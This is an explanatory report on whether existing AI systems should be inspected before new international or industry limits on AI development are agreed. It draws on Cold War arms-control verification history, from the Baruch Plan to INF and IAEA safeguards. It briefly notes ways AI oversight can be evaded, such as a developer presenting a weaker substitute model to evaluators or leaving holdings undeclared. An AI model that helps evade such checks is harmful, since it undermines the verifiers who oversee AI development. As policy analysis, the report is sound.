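# Should existing AI systems be inspected before new limits on AI are agreed?

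## What does it mean to inspect existing AI systems before agreeing new limits?

Governments and AI companies spent much of 2026 discussing limits on future AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan in September for slowing the most advanced work, and the heads of some rival companies backed at least part of it, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported. Such limits concern models that nobody has trained yet. Prior inspection means requiring someone to examine existing systems before the parties negotiate a limit, sign it or let it take effect.

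Suppose two governments are considering a cap on the computing power that may be used to train any new AI model. Each can see what the other country's companies have released, but can't see their unreleased models or count the chips in their data centres. Before the governments argue about the size of the cap, they have to decide whether to inspect before or after they sign an agreement. They also have to settle what to inspect and who may do it.

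Outsiders know rather little about existing AI systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to support common limits for all developers. His chart extended beyond GPT-6.2 to a further internal model. Competitors and foreign governments learned this much because OpenAI chose to publish it. AI companies normally guard such figures as trade secrets, and no comparable figures from other companies were available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

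### What there is to inspect

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one takes specialised chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU, and a big training job occupies thousands of them for months. During pretraining, a program works through a very large body of data and learns to predict what comes next. Each wrong guess leads to small adjustments in an enormous set of numbers, whose final values are the model's weights. Developers measure the size of the job by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. They can score the result by log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

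After pretraining, developers fine-tune the weights, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training favours whatever worked. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On his reading, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. If he is right, an inspector who saw only the pretraining scores in late 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress since 2023. But the chart covers only one company, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artefact of the measurement.

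An inspector might ask for the chips, the weights and any copies of them, the training data, the code, and the records of what ran on which machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the work is the same whatever the rule is, because before running any test, someone has to establish which models, data and code a developer used. The chips are at least physical objects, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that millions of relevant chips already existed and that, to their knowledge, no one had tracked them centrally.

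Scher and Thiergart also point out that some people use "frontier" in a second sense, for any model above a fixed level of dangerous capability, regardless of how it compares with other models. The choice of sense matters for existing systems because a model that was among the best in 2025 is no longer frontier in the sense of "most capable" once better ones appear, but its weights can still do everything they could before.

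### The terms

The existing stock is what a party has built by the time a deal is being negotiated: its trained models, the copies of their weights, and the chips used to train and run them. This includes an unreleased model that is on a company's servers in the week talks open.

A limit on future development restricts what anyone may build or train from now on. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training runs, measured in FLOP, and check the cap by tracking AI chips. People would keep the AI applications they already use. Other limits are based on capability instead of computation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction produce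 AIs above a specified capability level.

A declaration is a party's statement of what it holds, such as a list of its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. A baseline declaration states what the party holds on the day an agreement begins. An inspection is a check by outsiders who get direct access to what is being checked. In the simplest scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, a country reports its data centres and counts the chips in them, and inspectors then visit to see whether a random sample of those chips is there. A baseline inspection checks the baseline declaration, usually soon after the agreement enters into force.

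Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the items on the list are as described, and whether it is complete, meaning that the party left nothing off. Counting chips in a listed building is a good test of correctness but a poor test of completeness, because inspectors won't be shown a data centre that the party never mentioned. Baker and colleagues build their framework on this distinction. They separate checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, which includes looking for unexplained use of known data centres and for unknown ones.

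An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Baker and colleagues give the example of tests that try to measure how far a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties in evaluating a rival's model is knowing that it is the one the developer actually trained or deployed, and not a weaker substitute.

"Audit" is the least precise of these terms. It usually means examining records and conduct against a standard. For example, an outside firm might review a developer's training logs and security procedures and report whether the company followed its own safety policy. Such an audit may not involve testing the model. Press coverage often uses "auditor" for people who would also do evaluations, so a promise of "independent audits" doesn't make clear whether anyone will examine the model's weights.

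Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. It can draw on declarations, inspections, evaluations, satellite images, whistleblowers and spies. For example, if a treaty caps training runs, a verifier might re-run part of a declared job to confirm that it happened as stated. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of verification in much the same way, and examines how broad aims for AI governance can become concrete claims that somebody can check. Baker and colleagues caution that even if a verifier proves that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, this doesn't establish whether that number had anything to do with the danger.

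"Verification" is a slightly odd word for prior inspection, because it means checking conduct against a rule, and there is no rule before an agreement. At that point, inspectors can check only the other side's claim about its holdings, if it has made one.

### Before talks, before signature, before the start

People who say that inspection must come first can mean any of three different orders of events. Two other arrangements don't require inspection first.

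| Arrangement | Order of events |
|---|---|
| Inspection before talks | inspect → negotiate → sign → limit starts |
| Inspection before signature | negotiate → inspect → sign → limit starts |
| Inspection before the limit starts | negotiate → sign → inspect → limit starts |
| Baseline inspection after signature | negotiate → sign → limit starts → inspect |
| No inspection of stocks | negotiate → sign → limit starts |

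If inspection comes before talks, the inspectors have no draft agreement to work from. They can't know which facts matter because the parties haven't decided whether the eventual deal will count chips, training compute or capability. The parties would also have to negotiate a separate understanding to let the inspectors in. Even opening talks is sensitive between the United States and China. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

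With inspection before signature, inspectors start work after negotiators have drafted the agreement. If the draft caps new training runs at 10^27 FLOP, for example, the inspectors know to ask for the computing records of the largest models each side has already trained. Each government then sees the findings before deciding whether to sign.

An inspection before the limit starts differs from a baseline inspection in what happens when a government turns the inspectors away. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the parties have already signed, and the agreement can give inspectors a right of entry. If the limit takes effect only after the inspection, a refusal keeps it from binding anyone, including the government that refused. A baseline inspection takes place once the limit is in force, so refusing it is a breach. A government that accepts those terms relies, when it signs,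 on the other side's declaration, if there is one, and on its own intelligence.

Parties can verify some of what a limit covers without inspecting existing stocks. They would monitor only what each side adds later, and would not learn what the other side already holds. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced new AI chips, so the parties could in principle track each new chip from the factory and leave older ones uncounted. How useful this would be depends on the kind of limit.

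Inspections can also vary in scope, whatever their timing. A government might insist on counting chips before it signs an agreement but not ask to inspect any models.

### Who inspects whom

In a deal between rivals, each state may send its own inspectors. For example, American officials would count chips in Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials would do the same in American ones. Or the two states could use an international body whose inspectors answer to neither of them. Scher and Thiergart imagine international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to keep registered chips from being secretly removed.

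A government can also inspect companies at home, and China and the United States differ in their powers to do so. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's binding rules let regulators examine training data and algorithms when a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Regulators can then look back at how the company trained the underlying model. In the United States, no federal law or regulation obliges developers to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials using export controls as a de facto licensing system, deciding which models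 go to the public and which only to approved users. But licensing one model does not necessarily show officials what else a company holds, including its next model.

Domestic inspection affects international agreements because a government cannot declare what it does not know. According to Delo's commentary, leading companies in the United States and China do not currently supply the information needed for the AI incident reporting channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026. Inspection capacity is also limited. The main American testing centre has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart. China's authority over companies is broad but split among several agencies, some of which lack the necessary technical staff, while many of the best experts work in private institutes that have no power to demand access.

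Finally, a company may invite an assessor of its own choosing. Amodei's plan calls for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company, including office access, a badge and a laptop. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Zhao sees the main contrast with Chinese practice as who gets access and when, because an embedded evaluator would be present while the model is being trained. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such auditing remains voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish what they are committing to. A foreign government would also ask whether it would ever see the findings.

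### What kind of agreement

The same words also cover agreements of very different force. A deal between states binds governments, which must then make their companies comply. Some of these deals contain no limit. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 have no verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than arms control. Amodei's list of possible international agreements starts with a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, followed by testing before release, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a full pause. He expects each to be harder to get than the one before.

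A pact between companies, such as the one Pachocki proposes, needs no treaty but binds only those that join. It may need help from a government, since competitors who agree to slow down together can run into antitrust law. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, noted that Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would verify the milestone developers must reach before going past the limit.

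Domestic law can bind every developer within a country's jurisdiction, including those that would never have signed a pact, and can require them to let inspectors in. It does not give a foreign rival the right to inspect them. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then try to expand it into international coordination, although its longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts the international agreement first.

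## When have states limited weapons without first inspecting what they had?

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the early Cold War arguing over whether inspection should come before disarmament, and neither accepted the other's position. They signed arms agreements in 1963 and 1972 without settling the argument, by limiting things that each could observe from outside the other's territory. They also signed a ban on biological weapons that had no inspectors and was very hard to monitor from outside, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

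### Control first or disarmament first

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting all atomic energy work under an international authority. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for the authority to own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, license and inspect less dangerous work, and survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its first tasks. Once that system was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

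This order suited the United States, which had the bombs and would keep them while governments built up the authority. It would share most of its technical knowledge only after they had ratified the treaty. Meanwhile, the authority's staff would be looking for uranium in the Soviet Union. If the scheme had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have revealed a good deal about its mines and plants, while the United States would still have had its weapons. Baruch defended the order by arguing that a country needs more than words before it gives up a winning weapon. He thought another state might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but one that seized an international plant might do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

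Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with his own treaty text, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the parties would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws against violations within six months. A separate proposal on control concerned peaceful uses of atomic energy.

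Only the United States had any stocks to destroy, and it would have disarmed within three months in return for a Soviet promise not to build a weapon that the Soviet Union didn't yet have. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. In July, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. He wanted the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, to deal with violators.

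The talks might have failed whatever the order of steps, because the Soviet leaders may not have wanted an agreement. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

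### Hidden stocks and open skies

By 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, so a ban would no longer have disarmed only one of them, but it had also become harder to check. In a disarmament plan presented on 10 May, the Soviet Union conceded that a state could evade international control and secretly make nuclear weapons. It also argued that states mistrusted each other too much to open the industrial sites their security depended on, so an agreement that claimed to provide for such inspection "would create a false sense of security". The next day Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) treats the plan's concession as the end of Soviet demands for a simple ban without inspection.

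Inspectors had no dependable way to show that a state held no bombs beyond those it declared. The Soviet plan still called for complete nuclear disarmament. It tried to get around this problem by proposing that governments build trust by settling the main Cold War disputes, and that observers be placed at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. The observers would look for preparations for a surprise attack rather than for hidden bombs.

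Western delegates welcomed much of the plan, which accepted several of their earlier positions. But Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, later said it was misleading to demand total abolition while admitting that states could evade control. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*, he argued that even a slight error or deception would be decisive with nuclear weapons, unlike with conventional ones. The American delegate Henry Cabot Lodge told the United Nations that a disarmament plan could include eliminating nuclear weapons only once there was an effective way to control their elimination, and that this would take new technology.

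At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower responded to Soviet secrecy with his Open Skies offer, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The offer was in effect a declaration and inspection of existing forces without any agreement to limit weapons, though Western leaders said disarmament could follow later. The Soviet Union would have gained less than the United States, since foreigners could already learn a lot about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. Soviet Premier Bulganin declined aerial inspection again in February 1956.

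In May 1955, Eisenhower agreed with his advisers that banning nuclear weapons had little chance of removing the danger, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). He asked them to pay more attention to the planes, submarines and missiles that would carry the bombs. These are much larger than a warhead and harder to hide, and the 1972 agreement would count the launchers for two of the three.

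### Checking what is destroyed and checking what is kept

Suppose a country says it has 1,000 missiles and agrees to destroy 300. If inspectors can only watch the 300 being destroyed, they can't tell whether the country has 700 left or 1,200. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over this problem at disarmament talks in 1960. Clemens and Griffiths recount that the Soviet Union refused to let anyone verify the announced figures from which each side would make its cuts. The American delegation thought inspectors under the Soviet plan could only have counted what a government said it was eliminating.

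The talks collapsed that June. A year later, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, tried to agree on principles for restarting them. Both governments now claimed to seek "general and complete disarmament", which meant abolishing national armed forces in stages, except for those a country needed to keep order at home. Zorin wanted strict controls on each step, but according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961), he said that control beyond the disarmament measures amounted to gathering intelligence. McCloy acknowledged that inspection could cause problems for both countries, but he saw no good reason for the United States to stop demanding real verification.

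The dispute was over one sentence in the American draft, which said that verification should ensure both that agreed reductions took place and that the forces and arms each state kept did not exceed agreed levels at any stage. Zorin accepted everything in the draft except this sentence. McCloy and Dean, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, advised Washington to drop it and restate the American position in a separate letter. They wanted to make clear that the United States was not requiring a settlement of the issue "as a precondition to resumption of the negotiations". They also feared that refusing a text the Soviet Union had otherwise accepted would make the United States seem to be looking for a pretext to avoid agreement.

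The United States took the advice, and on 20 September Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent the General Assembly the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* without the disputed sentence. Inspectors would have unrestricted access, without veto, to all places "as necessary for the purpose of effective verification", and the extent of control would depend on what the disarmament measures in each stage required. Each government could interpret this wording as supporting its own position.

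The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records the two sides arguing the point in public eight weeks later. Zorin objected that the American plan offered small cuts and sweeping inspection. In its first stage, each country would reduce its armed forces to 2.1 million people, while inspectors would examine all its remaining forces and arms, its atomic industry and its means of delivering nuclear weapons. He said this would give an advantage to states with aggressive intentions, and called it "a legalized espionage system". Adlai Stevenson, for the United States, replied that there was no point in watching a country destroy a weapon if it might be making two others to replace it. The country could, he said, scrap obsolete equipment in front of inspectors and end the first stage with a larger arsenal than it started with.

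Both objections were valid. Counting destroyed weapons gives little idea of the danger that remains, and a verified list of the remaining weapons and their locations would help anyone planning to attack them. Secrecy could also hide weakness. Zorin told the committee that everyone knew the Soviet Union was ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. By then, American satellite photographs were showing that it was behind, and inspectors at Soviet missile bases would have confirmed this.

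The American demand to inspect retained arms is the closest precedent for demanding an inspection of existing AI systems before new limits. The United States wanted to know what weapons the Soviet Union would still have under an agreement, and the Soviet Union regarded that information as a military asset. But McCloy asked for less than prior inspection. He wanted inspectors to check retained arms as disarmament proceeded, and he did not make acceptance of even that principle a condition for talks.

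American officials were also less united in private about how much they needed to know. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records Kennedy's senior advisers discussing the "verification of remainders", meaning checks on the weapons each side kept. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, agreed that very deep cuts would require it. For cuts of 30%, and possibly 50%, he thought the United States might be safe if inspectors visited only the factories and the weapons being destroyed. By then, officials thought an error of 15% either way in the number of missiles was not very significant. On this reasoning, deeper cuts make it more important to inspect existing weapons, because a few dozen hidden missiles matter much more if both sides have promised to keep none than if both keep a thousand.

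### Limits that each side could watch from home

The first major agreement concerned nuclear tests. A test in the open air releases radioactive debris that an aircraft can collect far from the site, and the United States detected the first Soviet test this way in 1949. An underground test keeps most of its debris in the ground, and a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it wanted seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

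The governments avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests. The United States and Britain had offered to ban atmospheric tests alone in 1961, as Stevenson reminded the United Nations, but the Soviet Union would then accept a test ban only as part of general disarmament. It dropped that condition in 1963. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in Moscow on 5 August, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground, as long as the debris stays within the testing country's borders.

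The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no inspectors and does not require parties to declare how many bombs they hold. To check another party's compliance, a government has to detect any new explosion in a prohibited place, which it can do without knowing how many warheads are already in storage. The drawback is that the treaty did little to restrain weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, moving them underground. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 later set out to cap the size of those underground tests.

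SALT I dealt more directly with existing stocks because it froze forces that were already in place. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, from which it takes its name, opened in 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had photographic satellites. Most long-range land-based missiles stood in silos, concrete-lined shafts that took many months to build and whose construction was visible from space. Missile submarines took several years to build, in shipyards that were also visible to satellites. The Interim Agreement, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972 for a five-year term, therefore limited launchers, meaning the silos and other fixed launch sites on land and the missile tubes in submarines.

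Under the agreement, neither country could start building additional fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. A protocol limited the United States to 710 missile tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62. To build up to its limit, a country had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one it added.

The 1972 SALT I interim agreement gave no totals for land-based missile launchers. The United States had 1,054 and estimated from its own intelligence that the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including those under construction. Soviet negotiators did not provide a figure. Each government therefore worked out its own baseline for the other. The agreement relied on "national technical means", a state's own monitoring from outside another's territory, chiefly by satellite. Inspectors first checked declared missile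 stocks on the ground under the INF Treaty of 1987.

Satellites would have been less useful if each side had been free to hide its launchers, so in Article V both governments promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. When either government noticed something odd from outside, it could ask about it in a joint commission. Soviet officials complained there about shelters the Americans had placed over missile silos during construction work, and the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that turned out to be for launch control.

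SALT I left a great deal uncounted:

- bombers
- missiles in storage
- mobile land-based launchers
- the number of warheads on each missile

The omission of multiple warheads mattered most. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Satellite images could show how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries therefore added thousands of warheads during the 1970s without breaking the freeze. American negotiators had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union partly because the United States was ahead in bombers and multiple warheads, which the freeze did not restrict.

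### The Biological Weapons Convention

The same two governments also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, about six weeks before SALT I. It prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention entered into force in March 1975, and parties that had such weapons were to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use within nine months. But it did not require parties to declare their stocks, and it gave nobody the right to check that the stocks were gone.

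An early British draft would have had the United Nations Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. Negotiators dropped this, and the final text directs complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. The treaty resembled Gromyko's plan of 1946, with a ban, a short deadline for destroying stocks, and enforcement by the Security Council, but this time the United States accepted it. Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after advisers questioned its military value, so American officials had less reason to insist on inspection than with nuclear weapons.

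The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, placing much of the new work in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and older military laboratories came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it from outside. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

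An inspection before signature would not necessarily have prevented this. In 1972, inspectors with free access could have found the older military laboratories and anything stored there, but much of the Biopreparat network did not exist yet. To find it, they would have had to return repeatedly and enter sites that the Soviet government described as civilian.

### What outsiders could see

The Partial Test Ban and SALT I worked without prior inspection because a rival could probably have detected a significant violation without the violator's permission. Fallout drifted across borders, and new silos took months to dig. By contrast, a plant growing anthrax for weapons can look like a vaccine plant from above, since both use fermenters and the obvious differences are indoors. Although nuclear tests could be detected, the Soviet Union broke an informal moratorium on them in 1961, and Stevenson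 cited this to argue against any promise without inspection. But the United States learned of the Soviet tests at once and resumed its own within weeks, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme went on for more than a decade before Western governments had an insider's account.

The two nuclear agreements also left both sides with so many weapons that modest cheating could not decide a war. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed no weapons, so Wiesner's tolerance for error does not apply to it. Even an honest count of stocks would have given limited reassurance, because a laboratory that kept a small sample of a bacterium could grow a new supply.

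## How did later treaties check existing stocks after signature?

From 1987 onwards, inspectors counted existing weapons under arms treaties, but only after governments had agreed on the limit. Each government handed over figures with the treaty or soon after joining it, and inspectors checked those figures before or while the government got rid of the weapons. This worked well for the places a government had listed, but it was much harder to show that the list was complete, and several governments had left things out.

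### The INF Treaty step by step

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, promising that their countries would destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers. Under SALT I each side had made its own estimate of the other's missiles, but the INF Treaty came with a memorandum in which each government listed what it held on 1 November 1987. The memorandum included numbers, dimensions, photographs of each type of missile and the coordinates of each site, according to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website.

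The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and both governments updated their lists that day.

| Declared on 1 June 1988 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
| All listed items, including support equipment | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Sites | 31 | 130 |

Baseline inspections had to take place between 30 and 90 days after entry into force. They began on 1 July and ended on 29 August. An inspection team flew to an agreed point of entry and named the site it wanted to see only after it had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors could stay for up to 24 hours and look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a listed item. They therefore needed reliable dimensions, so each country also sent a special team to measure samples of the other's equipment. The American team went to six Soviet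 sites and randomly chose one missile, one launcher and one piece of associated equipment of each type.

According to FAS, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections, covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. The inspectors counted 7,681 items, while the two declarations listed 7,771. Destruction had already started, which may explain some of the difference.

The remaining Soviet site was a missile factory at Votkinsk. A single count would have been of little use there, because the factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that inspectors had to be sure no SS-20 was leaving the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25. American inspectors therefore kept a permanent watch at the gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant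 in Magna, Utah.

The Soviet Union began destroying missiles on 22 July 1988, before the baseline was complete. American inspectors watched these first eliminations while other teams were still counting elsewhere, according to FAS. The treaty allowed 18 months for eliminating the shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest. The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991. By then the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website. They had declared the same number in June 1988.

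Inspections continued for a decade after that. The treaty, whose text FAS reproduces, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors used these visits to check whether a base had quietly gone back to its old use. When the inspections ended on 31 May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 of all kinds and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to the American government's International Information Programs.

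The United States learned a great deal about the listed sites this way, but much less about the rest of the Soviet Union. Roland Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, said three weeks after the baseline that inspectors could visit specific sites and come back more confident about them. FAS quotes him as adding that it was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". Some American intelligence analysts suspected that the Soviet Union had built more SS-20s than it declared. The baseline inspectors couldn't settle this, because they had no right to enter a warehouse that wasn't on the list. To check unlisted sites, the United States still relied on satellites and its other intelligence.

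It could accept the doubt partly because the treaty banned these missiles completely. A single SS-20 seen anywhere after 1991 would have been a violation, whereas under a cap someone would have had to show that the missile put the total over the limit. The Soviet Union also couldn't test-fire a hidden missile without risking discovery, and, as with SALT I, a little cheating would not have changed the balance between the two countries.

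The treaty eventually ended even though its baseline was accurate. In the 2010s the United States accused Russia of developing a new missile within the banned range, which Russia denied. This missile did not exist when inspectors made their counts in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal.

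### START I and the long wait

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed the same order for much larger forces. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, with declarations that listed about 2,250 American and 2,500 Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. Each side agreed to cut these to 1,600 within seven years of entry into force. The declarations credited each side with more than 10,000 warheads, and the treaty limited each to 6,000.

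Inspectors arrived less than seven months after the INF Treaty was signed, but START I inspections began more than three years after signature. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and START I could not take effect until the last three had agreed to give theirs up. It entered into force in December 1994, and baseline inspections followed in the first half of 1995.

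Washington and Moscow both began retiring weapons in the early 1990s, without waiting for inspectors to confirm the starting figures. They could already watch silos, submarines and bombers by satellite and compare the images with the declarations. But by 1995 the original declarations, which described forces as of September 1990, were well out of date, so inspectors had to work from updated ones.

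### Starting inventories under nuclear safeguards

Missiles are large and built one at a time, so they are easier to count than the material for a nuclear bomb, which can be metal, powder, gas or residue in a pipe. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to show that they are keeping the promise. A state that joins signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, then sends it an initial report listing all the nuclear material the state holds on a given date.

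Inspectors check that the report is correct by counting and weighing containers and analysing samples. They also check that it is complete, which means finding out whether the state ever had material that isn't in the report. One way is to work out how much its plants could have produced and compare that with what it declares. In principle, the agency can also demand a "special inspection" of a place the state has not listed. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the agency has in practice forfeited this right by hardly ever using it, because such a demand can set off a diplomatic crisis. Kelley, who took part in inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, says the agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary.

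For years, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme alongside the facilities they were inspecting. Soon afterwards, they found inconsistencies in North Korea's initial declaration. South Africa's report reached the agency between these two discoveries, and other governments wanted to know whether it was complete.

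### South Africa's missing history

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. Its government decided to end the programme in 1989, melted down the cores and moved the last of the uranium back to its Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991. Ten days later its safeguards agreement with the IAEA entered into force, and on 30 October the government sent in its initial report, which listed plants and quantities of uranium. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, points out in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the report did not mention the weapons.

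The IAEA's members asked it to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Inspectors focused mainly on the Pilot Enrichment Plant, which had made all of the country's highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a much larger waste stream with less. The plant had closed in 1990, and workers had removed its most sensitive parts, so inspectors couldn't watch it run.

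The inspectors reconstructed the plant's history from its records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the corporation first offered the plant's operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. They then obtained accounting records and electricity figures going back to 1980. The electricity figures helped because an enrichment plant can't produce much without using power, and forging them to match every other record would have been hard. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors compared the records with one another and with samples of the uranium.

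The records were consistent, but inspectors found an apparent discrepancy in the amount of uranium-235. The amount entering the plant as raw material should equal the amount leaving it as product and waste, apart from losses. Inspectors thought the discrepancy might come from poor measurement of the waste, which plant managers had regarded as nearly worthless.

*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) shows how much this mattered. The plant had produced about 370 tonnes of waste, stored in some 600 cylinders. The waste contained on average 0.456% uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, or about 263 kilograms of uranium-235 across the 370 tonnes. The usual margin of two standard errors is therefore 526 kilograms, the figure the corporation itself published.

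The corporation also said that this margin was more than five times the discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this that the calculations pointed to between 88 and 105 kilograms more uranium-235 than South Africa had declared as highly enriched uranium. He estimated that the whole stock could have made 12 bombs of the Hiroshima type, so the difference was enough for one or two. Because the difference was well within the margin of error, it was not evidence of hidden material, but the balance alone could not rule out a hidden bomb either.

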